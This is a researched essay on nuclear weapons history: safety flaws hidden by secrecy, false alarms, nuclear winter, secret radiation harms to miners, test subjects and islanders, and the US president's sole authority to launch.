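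Then Senator John Glenn, in New Mexico to help a colleague's campaign, happened to hear a briefing by Peurifoy and promised to raise the matter with the Energy Secretary. In May 1990 *The Washington Post* reported the dangers, and the directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators that they wanted the missile off alert. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) quotes one of them, Albert Narath of Sandia, as saying he would like "the exposure" reduced. Narath was one of the two vice presidents who had opposed the repairs in 1974. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert in June, and a joint study by the Defense and Energy departments confirmed in July that it was not safe enough.

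Stevens worked closely with Peurifoy and admits that other people would tell the story differently, but the dates are hard to explain away. The armed services preferred to spend money on new weapons, and the laboratory and the Pentagon each had a reputation to protect. Ignorance among insiders cannot explain the delay, because about 5,000 people had seen Sandia's briefing by 1990. Secrecy kept the warning among people who could ignore it without consequences for themselves.

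### The Drell panel

In June 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the whole arsenal. They published most of their findings that December in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). Only 52% of US weapons had the modern electrical system, 18 years after Sandia had developed it. New three-dimensional computer calculations had also shown that an accidental nuclear explosion was more likely for some warheads than the designers had believed.

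The panel also raised doubts about a new weapon, the W88 warhead on the Navy's Trident II missile. Its designers had used a conventional high explosive that can go off in a fire or crash. A safer "insensitive" explosive existed, but it has about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so the warhead would have been heavier. The designers had also placed the warheads close to a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. Cheney said the W88 met all the safety standards, and the Navy kept the design.

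The physicists also explained why faults had lasted so long. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and most members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. An officer who found a problem might therefore harm his career. The panel proposed "Red Teams" of people who had not worked on a weapon to look for its faults and take unresolved disputes to the two cabinet secretaries. It also wanted designers to have to prove a weapon safe, instead of critics having to prove it dangerous.

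These reviewers had clearances, and Foster had once directed a weapons laboratory. They differed from earlier reviewers mainly in answering to Congress and publishing their conclusions. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* reports that their concerns were mostly resolved by 1995, partly because the government had retired so many old weapons. The end of the Cold War had made that much easier.

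### What does a perfect record prove?

On September 18, 1980, a technician working on a Titan II missile in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket. It fell about 70 feet, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded early the next morning, killing one airman, injuring 21 other people and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not explode or leak.

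The Air Force already knew the Titan II was dangerous, because a propellant leak at another silo had killed two airmen in 1978. It kept the missiles because they carried the largest US warheads and nobody wanted to give them up without getting something in return. Secrecy probably did little to delay their retirement, but it hampered the emergency response because the Air Force would not tell Arkansas officials whether a warhead was there.

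Defenders of the weapons establishment can rightly say that no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident. The Livermore physicist Ray Kidder called the nuclear safety record "perfect" in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*. Insiders also caught many faults before they did harm. While preparing a missile-defence system in the early 1970s, the Sandia analyst Jack Hickman found that a single electrical fault could launch an interceptor, and the Army corrected the problem before deployment. A safety review also found that a submarine crew member could launch a Polaris missile by tampering with some metal shields (National Security Archive, 2022), and the Navy spent millions of dollars on the repair.

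Still, a perfect record is weaker evidence than it sounds. The Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons from 1950 to 1980. The table shows how likely it is that none of 32 accidents would cause a nuclear explosion if each had the same chance of causing one.

| Chance of a nuclear explosion in each accident | Chance of none in 32 accidents |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.997% |
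| 1% | 72% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 9% | 5% |

The accident record makes a risk much above 9% per accident hard to believe, but it can't show whether the risk is one in a million or one in a hundred. In some of the early accidents, the bomb had no nuclear core and couldn't have produced a nuclear explosion. Confidence that the risk is as low as one in a million has to come from tests and analysis. Stevens himself wrote that the public should realise that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

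### False alarms

An error in a warning system could start a war even if the weapons had no faults. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him on board. Within minutes officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Someone had let data from a training exercise into the live system.

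On June 3, 1980, and again three days later, screens at several command posts showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. A computer chip worth less than a dollar had caused the false alarms. The system constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip sometimes put a 2 in place of a 0.

The Soviet early-warning system failed on September 26, 1983, a few weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. It showed one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he didn't think the United States would start a war with five missiles. He was guessing, but he was right. A satellite had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

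The American press reported the alarms of 1979 and 1980 quickly, and Congress investigated. The Air Force built a separate site for testing and changed the messages so that a similar fault would be easier to detect. The Soviet public did not learn about Petrov until the 1990s. He received a reprimand for leaving his logbook incomplete, and he later said that his superiors could not reward him without punishing the influential people who had built the system. Soviet engineers corrected the fault in secret, but the secrecy protected the people responsible and kept the United States from knowing how unreliable the Soviet system was.

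### Luck or good management?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Such systems are so complex that small failures combine in ways nobody expected, and they work so fast that one failure leads to another before anyone can step in. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work with very few accidents. They attributed the low accident rate to leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, thorough training and constant learning from mistakes.

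Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested these views against declassified records of US nuclear operations in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found that Perrow's theory fitted the record better, even though nuclear weapons should have been an easy case for the optimists, since everyone wanted to avoid an accident and no accident had caused a nuclear explosion. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, for example, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the signal for war to sound instead, and pilots were starting down the runway in nuclear-armed fighters when an officer drove out to stop them.

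Sagan also argued that backups can create new dangers. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a B-52 circling near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a lost signal meant an attack or a broken cable. In January 1968 the B-52 on duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one of them had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the plane, as it expected to in a Soviet attack.

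La Porte replied that he and his colleagues had tried to explain why some organisations do so well, and had never claimed that accidents were impossible. Much of the dispute is about how to interpret a near miss. At Goldsboro, the first investigators could point to the last switch, which worked, and Jones to the three other devices that didn't.

Sagan's strongest argument is about learning from mistakes, which even the optimists consider essential. Officers had career reasons to play down accidents, and secrecy made it easy for organisations to hide them from one another. When a warhead fell 75 feet inside a missile silo in South Dakota in 1964, the Air Force was ready to lift it out without specialist advice. Experts from the weapons laboratories had to persuade it to wait, because static electricity might have set off the explosives. In their report, they recommended that the laboratories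 send people to any future accident "whether requested or not".

### The fires that planners left out

Some errors were about what the weapons would do if they worked. A nuclear explosion destroys buildings by both blast and fire, and much of Hiroshima burned. Yet for decades US war planners calculated the damage from blast alone. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden asked how so many capable people could leave out something so obvious.

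Eden traced the omission to the Second World War, when American air planners aimed explosives at particular factories and became good at predicting blast damage. After the war, they based their methods for nuclear targeting on that knowledge, and the government funded more research on blast. Fire damage still seemed too unpredictable to calculate, largely because few people were paid to work on it. From the late 1970s, the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues developed a way to calculate it with Pentagon funding, but officials decided in the early 1990s not to use it.

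Defenders of the old method said that fire damage is too hard to predict because it depends on weather and on what there is to burn. Eden answered that a large nuclear weapon starts so many fires at once that they merge into one, which makes the result easier to predict. If she is right, leaving fire out was an error by the planners' own standards. They would have assigned more weapons than necessary to many targets and badly underestimated how many people an attack would kill.

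Habit and money explain this case better than secrecy does. The government had published a good deal about fire damage, and the planners were not hiding it. But the targeting manuals were secret, so outside fire experts could not see what the planners had left out. Even Brode, who knew both fire and the secret work well, took more than a decade to get as far as he did.

### Nuclear winter

Planners who ignored fire had little reason to think about smoke. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published an article in the Swedish environmental journal *Ambio* on what a nuclear war would do to the air. They had planned to write mainly about the ozone layer, but realised that burning forests, cities and oil fields could produce enough smoke to block much of the sunlight.

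Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan followed this up in *Science* in December 1983. They calculated that a large nuclear war could cool the interiors of the continents to between −15 and −25 °C for weeks or months, even in summer. Turco called this "nuclear winter". Most of the team studied the atmospheres of planets, including dust storms on Mars, though Turco worked for a defence contractor and knew the research on weapon effects well.

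Outsiders had an advantage here mainly because they came from other fields. Secrecy doesn't fully explain why the weapons programme had missed the problem for 37 years, because the National Academy of Sciences published an open study of the worldwide effects of nuclear war in 1975, and its experts considered dust and ozone but also overlooked smoke.

Their first answer was also too confident. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that included heat stored in the oceans and found much milder cooling, which some people called "nuclear autumn". Because the original calculation was in print, critics could see which assumptions mattered and correct them within three years, whereas Sandia's engineers had waited 16 years for the Pentagon to act on the SRAM-A.

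Later models revived some of the concern. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that 150 million tonnes of soot from a war between the United States and Russia would cool the Earth's surface by an average of 7 to 8 °C for years, because the soot would rise into the stratosphere, where no rain could wash it out. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would rise that high, so the climate would change little. Robock's group objected that the team had assumed too little fuel for crowded Asian cities.

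The National Academies reviewed the whole subject at Congress's request in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee took the danger of severe effects seriously but found large gaps in the evidence, especially about how much would burn, how much soot the fires would make and how high it would rise. It recommended better data and systematic comparisons between models. Scientists can do most of that work in the open, because what would burn in a city isn't secret, although the number of weapons aimed at it usually is.

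## What did nuclear secrecy hide from the people it harmed?

The officials who left the SRAM-A missile on alert did not want it to explode, so their delay was an error by their own standards. Other officials in the nuclear programme harmed people and kept the harm secret from them. These officials knew about the harm or could easily have found out. Their conduct counts as abuse if they could not have defended it in public, and some of them wrote that they doubted they could.

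### Plutonium and public relations

In January 1994 President Clinton appointed fourteen private citizens, most of them experts in fields such as medicine, ethics and law, to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. He ordered federal agencies to give the committee any relevant files, even secret ones. Its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995) reports nearly 4,000 experiments that the government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers and probably did no physical harm. Some raised children's risk of thyroid cancer by more than would be acceptable today, and in several studies patients died soon after receiving large doses.

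The most notorious experiment began in April 1945, when doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected plutonium into a hospital patient to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it. The project needed the answer to protect its own workers. By July 1947 eighteen patients had received injections, which nobody expected to help them.

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, formerly the project's deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because it contained nothing the rules protected. According to the committee's full *ACHRE Report*, the new Atomic Energy Commission reversed this. One of its declassification officers warned of "a devastating lawsuit". In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood Jr. wrote that the Commission wanted to release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and that such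 papers should be "secret". Deseret News quoted his memo in *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). A later, fuller report on the injections became the basis for plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971.

The same Commission wrote rules for experiments on patients that were ahead of their time. In 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that such experiments offer some hope of benefit and that the patients agree to them. His second letter on the subject used the phrase "informed consent". The Commission hardly circulated these rules, even among its own researchers, but it did use them to decide which reports of secret experiments to release. Reports on the plutonium injections did not qualify because the injections had not met the conditions.

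Officials told the public that they kept secrets only for national security, but the Advisory Committee found that insurance and public relations staff reviewed medical papers before release until at least April 1949. It also raised the possibility that some officials thought bad publicity would itself endanger national security by weakening support for the weapons programme. Even if they sincerely believed this, the same reasoning would justify hiding almost any wrong the programme did.

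In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million over the cases of twelve people who had been injected with plutonium or uranium. Nobody can identify most of the subjects of the other experiments, because only fragments of the records survive.

### The uranium miners

The Advisory Committee concluded that uranium miners faced the most serious risk of any group it studied. In 1948 the Commission offered a guaranteed price for uranium ore, and several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work on the Colorado Plateau. Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas whose decay produces particles that lodge in the lungs. Doctors had known since 1879 that miners in the same kind of rock in central Europe died of lung cancer.

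The US Public Health Service began measuring radon in the American mines in 1949 and found higher levels than anyone had reported in Europe. In January 1951 its staff told the Commission that the gas would probably injure the miners and that ventilation could remove it. But the staff needed the owners' permission to enter private mines, and got it by agreeing not to warn the miners. For years government doctors examined the miners' lungs without telling them why. The first federal warning that the committee could find was a 1959 pamphlet, which did not explain how large the risk was. Enforceable federal limits came in 1967. By 1990, 410 of the 4,100 miners in the study had died of lung cancer, when about 75 such deaths would have been normal.

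The Commission had handled beryllium, a toxic metal used in bombs, much better. Beryllium made workers ill and killed people who lived near a plant in Ohio. Newspapers reported the deaths in 1948, and the Commission set an exposure limit the same month, which its New York office made contractors obey. When the office wanted to put similar terms into uranium contracts, headquarters took uranium buying away from it. The Advisory Committee thought the essential difference was that beryllium poisoning appeared quickly and attracted publicity, whereas the miners' cancers took more than a decade to develop. Publicity seems to have helped, although the slow onset of the cancers also made their cause harder to prove.

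In *Begay v. United States* (1984), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona found that the Public Health Service had kept quiet about the danger for fear that many miners would quit and interrupt the supply of uranium. The Advisory Committee found no sign that officials had relied on national security when they decided not to ventilate the mines, though ventilation would have been fairly cheap. These findings concern different decisions, so they could both be right. Nobody needed to classify the danger in either account. Wilhelm Hueper, a government cancer specialist, had published a review of the European evidence in 1942. Ten years later, a Commission official got Hueper's superiors to order him to cut that evidence from a talk to Colorado doctors, and Hueper refused to give the talk.

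### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed for the United Nations. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. The National Security Archive quotes one weapons designer as saying, "We didn't know what the hell we were doing." Radioactive coral dust fell on inhabited atolls to the east and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Forecasters had warned that some winds were turning towards the islands, but the commanders went ahead. They took about two days to evacuate the 239 islanders on the worst-hit atolls.

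Simon, Bouville and colleagues, in *Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks in the Marshall Islands* (2010), reconstructed the doses from all 66 American tests there, using urine samples from 1954, soil surveys and old measurements of fallout. Adults on Rongelap, the worst-hit inhabited island, received about 7,600 milligrays to the thyroid from radioactive material they ate, drank or breathed in, and young children received about three times as much. A person normally receives a milligray or so a year from nature. The team estimated that the tests would eventually cause about 170 cancers among some 25,000 Marshallese, who would have had about 10,600 cancers anyway.

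At first the Commission called the explosion a "routine atomic test". Two weeks later the *Lucky Dragon* reached port with 23 sick men, one of whom died that September. Japanese chemists analysed the ash on the boat and found a kind of uranium from which other scientists could tell how the bomb worked. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London, concluded from their data that most of the bomb's energy came from splitting uranium, which meant it produced far more radioactive fallout than the public supposed. (Simon and colleagues list 9 of the 15 megatons as fission.) The Commission did not publish its own account of how far such fallout could spread until February 1955.

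American officials let the people of Rongelap go home in 1957. An opinion piece on Common Dreams (2010) argues that officials knew the doses would exceed American limits and wanted to study people living on contaminated land. The official calculation put radiation from the ground just under the limit, but it badly underestimated how much radiation people would take in from local food. Simon and colleagues found that doses from lingering radioactive material were generally small compared with those of the first days. The islanders also complained about how the researchers treated them. According to Newsday, a doctor employed by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which monitored the islanders, reported that they felt like guinea pigs after 20 years of annual examinations and few answers.

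In 1986 the Marshall Islands became independent under an agreement that gave them $150 million for nuclear claims and ended lawsuits worth $7.1 billion. According to Inkstick's *Forgotten Fallout*, thousands of documents about the islanders' exposure were still secret when they signed. A tribunal later awarded about $2.4 billion, but the fund had run out by 2009. New agreements in 2023 included a $700 million trust fund. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Formalizes Agreements With the Marshall Islands* (2023) reports that the Marshallese negotiator wanted to spend it on people harmed by nuclear or other military activities.

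### Downwind of Nevada

The United States also exploded about 100 bombs above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. Tourists in Las Vegas watched the flashes, but officials were less open about the danger. In a 1957 booklet, the Commission told people living nearby, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out." The main hazard was radioactive iodine, which fell on pasture and reached children's thyroids through milk. Congress ordered a national estimate of the doses in 1983, but the National Cancer Institute did not publish one until 1997. Scientists then calculated that the iodine might cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers, with a range from 11,000 to 212,000.

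Ranchers in Utah sued after more than 4,000 sheep died in 1953, and a judge accepted the government's argument that fallout was not to blame. In 1982 the same judge decided that government lawyers and officials had deceived him by withholding evidence. An appeals court disagreed and let the original verdict stand.

In 1990 Congress apologised and set up a programme to pay uranium miners, some participants in the nuclear tests and people who had lived downwind of them. Claimants must show that they have a listed illness and were in a covered place at a covered time, but they don't have to prove that radiation caused the illness. The programme closed to new claims in June 2024, and Congress revived it in July 2025. An earlier plan to expand it met opposition after budget analysts estimated the cost at $147.1 billion over ten years, according to Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation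 compensation to more people* (2025). The law now gives $100,000 to each downwinder who qualifies. It also covers more states and people who lived near waste left over from the bomb project.

Legis1 reported that by August 2026 the government had approved 51,994 claims worth over $3.3 billion, and 41,152 were pending. New claims must arrive by the end of 2027. Stone (2025) criticises this deadline because it leaves survivors wondering every few years whether Congress will renew the programme.

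### The baby teeth of St. Louis

Fallout also contains strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium and stores in bones and teeth. From 1953 the Commission collected human bones to measure it, in a secret programme called Project Sunshine. Collectors used a cover story to obtain the bones of stillborn infants. The Advisory Committee found that officials had explicitly considered public relations when they kept the sampling secret, and it had trouble finding any national security reason from the time. The Commission's scientists had published average strontium levels by 1957, but the public had to take the Commission's word for how they were obtained and what they meant.

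In December 1958 scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, including the biologist Barry Commoner and the physician Louise Reiss, began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. A tooth records how much strontium was in a child's diet around the time it formed, and children shed it without harm. The volunteers collected about 320,000 teeth. In 1961 Reiss reported in *Science* that strontium-90 had risen in children born in the early 1950s. Later results showed that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much in their teeth as children born in 1950.

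The survey measured exposure and did not show that any child became ill. It was valuable because parents knew what the scientists were doing, other laboratories could repeat the measurements, and the Commission could not withhold the results. Campaigners for a nuclear test ban soon used the results.

### Kyshtym and Windscale

In 1957, two serious accidents happened within two weeks of each other at plants that made plutonium for bombs. On September 29, a tank of radioactive waste exploded near Kyshtym, in the Urals, after its cooling failed. The fallout covered an area where about 270,000 people lived. Soviet officials did not tell the villagers they evacuated why they had to leave. They moved about 1,100 people within two weeks but took between eight months and nearly two years to move more than 9,000 others, who ate contaminated food while they waited.

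Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist in London, mentioned the disaster in *New Scientist* in 1976. The head of Britain's atomic energy authority called the story "rubbish". Medvedev then searched Soviet journals and found dozens of studies of fish, plants and animals contaminated with strontium and caesium. The studies did not explain how the radioactivity had got there, but they included so many large fish that the lakes had to be big, and only an enormous release could have contaminated big lakes so heavily. The CIA had known of an accident for more than fifteen years without telling the public. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989.

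The British accident was a fire in a reactor at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, on October 10. Within days officials had banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland, which probably prevented the worst doses to children. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was about to persuade the United States to share nuclear weapon secrets, and he feared that a frank report would suggest British incompetence. He withheld the inquiry's full report and published an edited version that emphasized the operators' mistakes. The full report came out in 1988.

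The government had also not mentioned that the fire released polonium. John Urquhart, an outside statistician, pointed this out in 1983. A 2007 estimate attributed about 240 cancers to the fire. Secrecy probably caused few of them, since the milk ban was public, but it left the operators with much of the blame for thirty years.

### The button at Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, secrecy contributed to the accident itself. The control rods in this type of Soviet reactor had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. If operators had pulled nearly all the rods out, pushing them back in could briefly increase the power at the bottom of the core. Engineers noticed this during tests at a Lithuanian plant in 1983. The reactor's designers told other plants that they would limit how far the rods could come out, but they did not. The men on duty at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986 did not know that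 their emergency shutdown button could make a runaway reaction worse. They had also broken several rules, and pressed the button when the reactor was in about the worst possible state.

Soviet officials blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident in the summer of 1986, and international safety experts largely accepted this until they revised their account in 1992. Moscow announced the accident only on April 28, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Children in the affected regions drank contaminated milk before the announcement and for some time after it. UN scientists attribute roughly 5,000 later thyroid cancers to the radiation. Poland, which found the fallout with its own instruments, began giving protective iodine on April 29 and reached more than ten million children. A prompt warning would have let Soviet parents stop giving their children fresh milk, at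 almost no cost.

### Polynesia and the problem of proof

France carried out 193 nuclear tests in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1996, 41 of them in the atmosphere. In 2021 the book *Toxique* used declassified files to argue that the state had underestimated the fallout. France's atomic energy commission spent €90,000 countering the book (Islands Business, *France spent €90,000 countering research into impact of Pacific nuclear tests*). In June 2025 a parliamentary inquiry contradicted President Macron and concluded that "there have been lies", according to Disclose's *Toxic*. The inquiry also urged France to ask Polynesia for forgiveness.

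The medical effect may nevertheless have been small. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* compared 395 people who had thyroid cancer with 555 who did not, and found no clear link with radiation dose. It estimated that the tests accounted for 2.3% of the lifetime risk of thyroid cancer. Showing that someone lied about fallout therefore doesn't establish that it caused many cancers. The table shows how much the share of cancers due to radiation varies between groups.

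| Group | Cancers counted | Share due to radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium miners, Colorado Plateau | Lung cancer deaths by 1990 | 82% (335 of 410) |
| Marshall Islanders | All cancers, lifetime | 1.6% (170 of 10,770) |
| French Polynesians | Thyroid cancers, lifetime | 2.3% |

The miners' figure counts every death above the expected number as due to radiation, while a later analysis concluded only that radon caused more than half. Either way, a miner with lung cancer could argue that the mines probably caused it. The tests may have caused a few thyroid cancers among Polynesians, but nobody can tell which ones, so a typical Polynesian with the disease could not make the same argument. If claimants have to prove their own cases, a state can harm some of them and pay none, but if the law presumes a link, most of the money goes to people whom the tests did not make ill.

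In testimony published by the Assemblée nationale, France's overseas minister told the inquiry that only cancers linked to the tests should qualify. Both houses of parliament have since voted unanimously for a presumption, though the Senate amended the bill when it voted in May 2026. The bill was not yet final that July. It left out people who lived in Polynesia only between 1975 and 1998, because its sponsor thought including them would make it harder to pass, according to Tahiti Infos' *Victims of nuclear power* (2026).

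### What did secrecy add?

Private companies have hidden the deadly effects of their products for decades without any power to classify documents. In 1935 the president of an American asbestos firm wrote to a lawyer at another that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Lawyers for sick workers obtained the letter only in the 1970s. Cigarette makers publicly disputed the link with lung cancer long after their own scientists had accepted it. Officials and employers at the uranium mines also agreed not to talk, so abolishing the Restricted Data category would not have saved the miners.

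Secrecy also did not cause every harm it later hid. Bravo's designers misjudged their bomb, and the islanders would have received much of their first dose even if the government had published everything. The Manhattan Project had good reason to study plutonium quickly, because its workers were handling it.

Until August 1945, secrecy made consent impossible, because the word "plutonium" was secret and doctors could not have told a patient what was in the syringe. The Smyth Report published the word that month, and only three of the eighteen injections came before it. For the other fifteen, the doctors could have explained what they were doing and chose not to.

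Classification most hindered outsiders trying to find out what had happened. Scientists could show that cigarettes cause cancer by asking patients how much they smoked, but villagers near Kyshtym could not report a radiation dose and might not even know they had received one. Anyone studying them would have needed measurements that the state held. Medvedev got around this by using journals, the Japanese chemists by using ash, and the St. Louis volunteers by using teeth. They succeeded because radioactivity, unlike many other sources of harm, leaves traces that anyone with the right equipment can measure.

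Secrecy blocked redress for some people, including the Marshallese who settled their claims without seeing the files. For others, the law was a bigger obstacle. In 1984 a judge found that the government had negligently failed to warn people downwind of the Nevada tests, and the Navajo miners' case detailed what officials had known. Both groups still lost, because the government cannot be sued for many of its policy decisions, and they needed Congress to compensate them. Asbestos companies had no such immunity, and lawsuits drove the largest into bankruptcy in 1982.

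The Advisory Committee accepted that some radiation research had to be secret for a time. It objected that agencies had often failed even to keep adequate records of who was at risk and how much radiation those people received. Such records can stay classified for as long as the secret matters, but if nobody makes them, later declassification cannot give people the evidence they need.

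## Who can order a nuclear strike, and who could stop it?

Fewer people control the decision to use nuclear weapons than any other decision about them. In the United States, the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Officials call this power sole authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) traces it to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

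Sole authority began as a way to prevent nuclear use. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) shows that President Truman played little part in the order to bomb Hiroshima. General Groves drafted it, and the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff approved it. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. The chief of staff wrote back that nobody was to use it on Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet he did not like killing "all those kids".

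In 1948, when President Truman's defense secretary wanted the armed forces to hold the atomic bombs, Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. That September the National Security Council made the president's control formal policy. Truman wanted this control to restrain the use of nuclear weapons, but its defenders today mostly argue that it lets the country use them quickly.

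### From warning to launch

If Russia launched missiles at the United States, satellites would detect the heat of their engines almost at once and send the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Officers there would judge whether the attack was real, and ground radars could add evidence about ten minutes after the launch. The officers would bring first senior officials and then the president into an emergency conference. The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, would probably explain the options. The defense secretary could give advice, as could the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the president's main military adviser, but the president doesn't have to ask for advice or follow it.

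A military aide who stays close to the president carries a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared attack plans. To order an attack, the president gives the Pentagon a code from a personal card. The code confirms the president's identity but does not launch weapons. Officers then turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which they can send within a minute. The message specifies the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons.

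The crews compare the message with codes from their own locked safes. Crews on land can launch their missiles about two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine crews after about fifteen. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that, so some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

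A few reluctant officers would probably not stop the launch. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two, and the missiles fire if any two crews turn their keys. Even if each crew independently had a 50% chance of refusing, there would be an 81% chance of the missiles launching.

### Refusing an order

Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's order. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet can suspend an unfit president, but to stop a strike they would have to do it before the order went out. The remaining check is every officer's duty to refuse an illegal order. Under the laws of war, an attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not harm civilians out of proportion to its military purpose.

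A crew in an underground bunker can't judge any of this, because the message does not explain why the president wants the attack. In practice the check depends on the head of Strategic Command and the senior officers at the Pentagon's command centre. Robert Kehler, who once ran Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle he could not imagine those officers simply answering, "You got it, boss." If he had received an unexpected order, he said, he would have asked what was happening and whether vital national interests were at stake.

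This is reassuring about a president who decides to start a war unprovoked, but less so about one who is already fighting. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, said there is not much protection against a president "being erratic in a war", when a strike is easier to justify. In his example, killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if someone could show that it would save 170 million American ones.

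An officer who wrongly refuses a lawful order in wartime can face the death penalty. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a revised order more often than to a refusal.

### Does it have to be one person?

Defenders of sole authority argue that it is fast, makes deterrence credible, and keeps civilians in command. All three arguments support sole authority more strongly for retaliation against a nuclear attack than for first use (using nuclear weapons before an enemy does).

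A president must decide quickly when missiles are on their way, but normally has much longer when considering first use. Van Buuren cites a 1985 American estimate that the government would have two or three days to decide on a nuclear strike if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. That is enough time to consult a group of legislators or judges, though perhaps not to hold a public debate, which might provoke the enemy to strike first.

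Even a reply might not have to be fast, because submarines at sea would survive an attack and could strike back weeks later. The leaders who can order a reply are more vulnerable. Suppose that officers have a 90% chance of reaching any one leader in time, independently of the others. A reply is then possible 81% of the time if two leaders must consent, and 99% of the time if either of them can order it alone. Requiring a second leader's consent would therefore make retaliation less certain than it is under sole authority. But anyone who wants retaliation to be as certain as possible should want several people to be able to order it, rather than only one.

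Deterrence depends on what an enemy believes, so nobody can show how certain retaliation has to be. Some strategists think any real chance of nuclear retaliation would be enough to hold an enemy back. First use raises a different problem, because the United States has promised to defend allies that have no nuclear weapons of their own. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that those allies want it to remain willing to use nuclear weapons against an enemy who does them extreme damage. If Congress had to approve first use, the allies might doubt the promise. This seems the best argument for letting a president order first use alone, though it means Americans accept a risk at home to reassure their allies.

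Truman's argument for civilian command is a good reason to put a civilian above the generals, but it doesn't explain why that civilian should decide without other civilians, such as members of Congress. Civilian control is also more precarious than it looks, according to CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, because presidents may defer to military expertise.

Presidents have so far been cautious. Kos's *A Sobering Duty*, a study of how each of them dealt with this power, found that most were horrified by the war plans they inherited. Many made nuclear threats but tried to avoid carrying them out. That is a good record, but it covers few people, and the next president may be different.

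### The commanders who could act alone

For part of the Cold War, people other than the president could start a nuclear attack. In the 1950s the United States had poor early warning and no reliable way to get the president's orders to its forces quickly. At a meeting in February 1956, President Eisenhower asked his advisers whether a commander who saw enemy bombers on radar, about to attack, wouldn't use every weapon he had.

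That April Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved broader instructions that let certain commanders order nuclear strikes in reply to a major attack if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him. Eisenhower worried about giving commanders too much freedom and was closely involved in drafting the instructions.

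President Kennedy left these instructions in place, although his national security adviser warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Separate standing orders called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China, whichever country was responsible, if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson revised those orders in October 1968, after every adviser at a meeting told him to. The last formal delegation, to the commander of North American air defence, seems to have ended in 1992.

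The National Security Archive, a research group that gets government documents declassified, published the first documentary evidence of these delegations in 1998 and Eisenhower's instructions in 2001. By then the policy was about forty years old. Van Buuren reports that American nuclear documents take 57 years on average to become public, so this delay was not unusually long.

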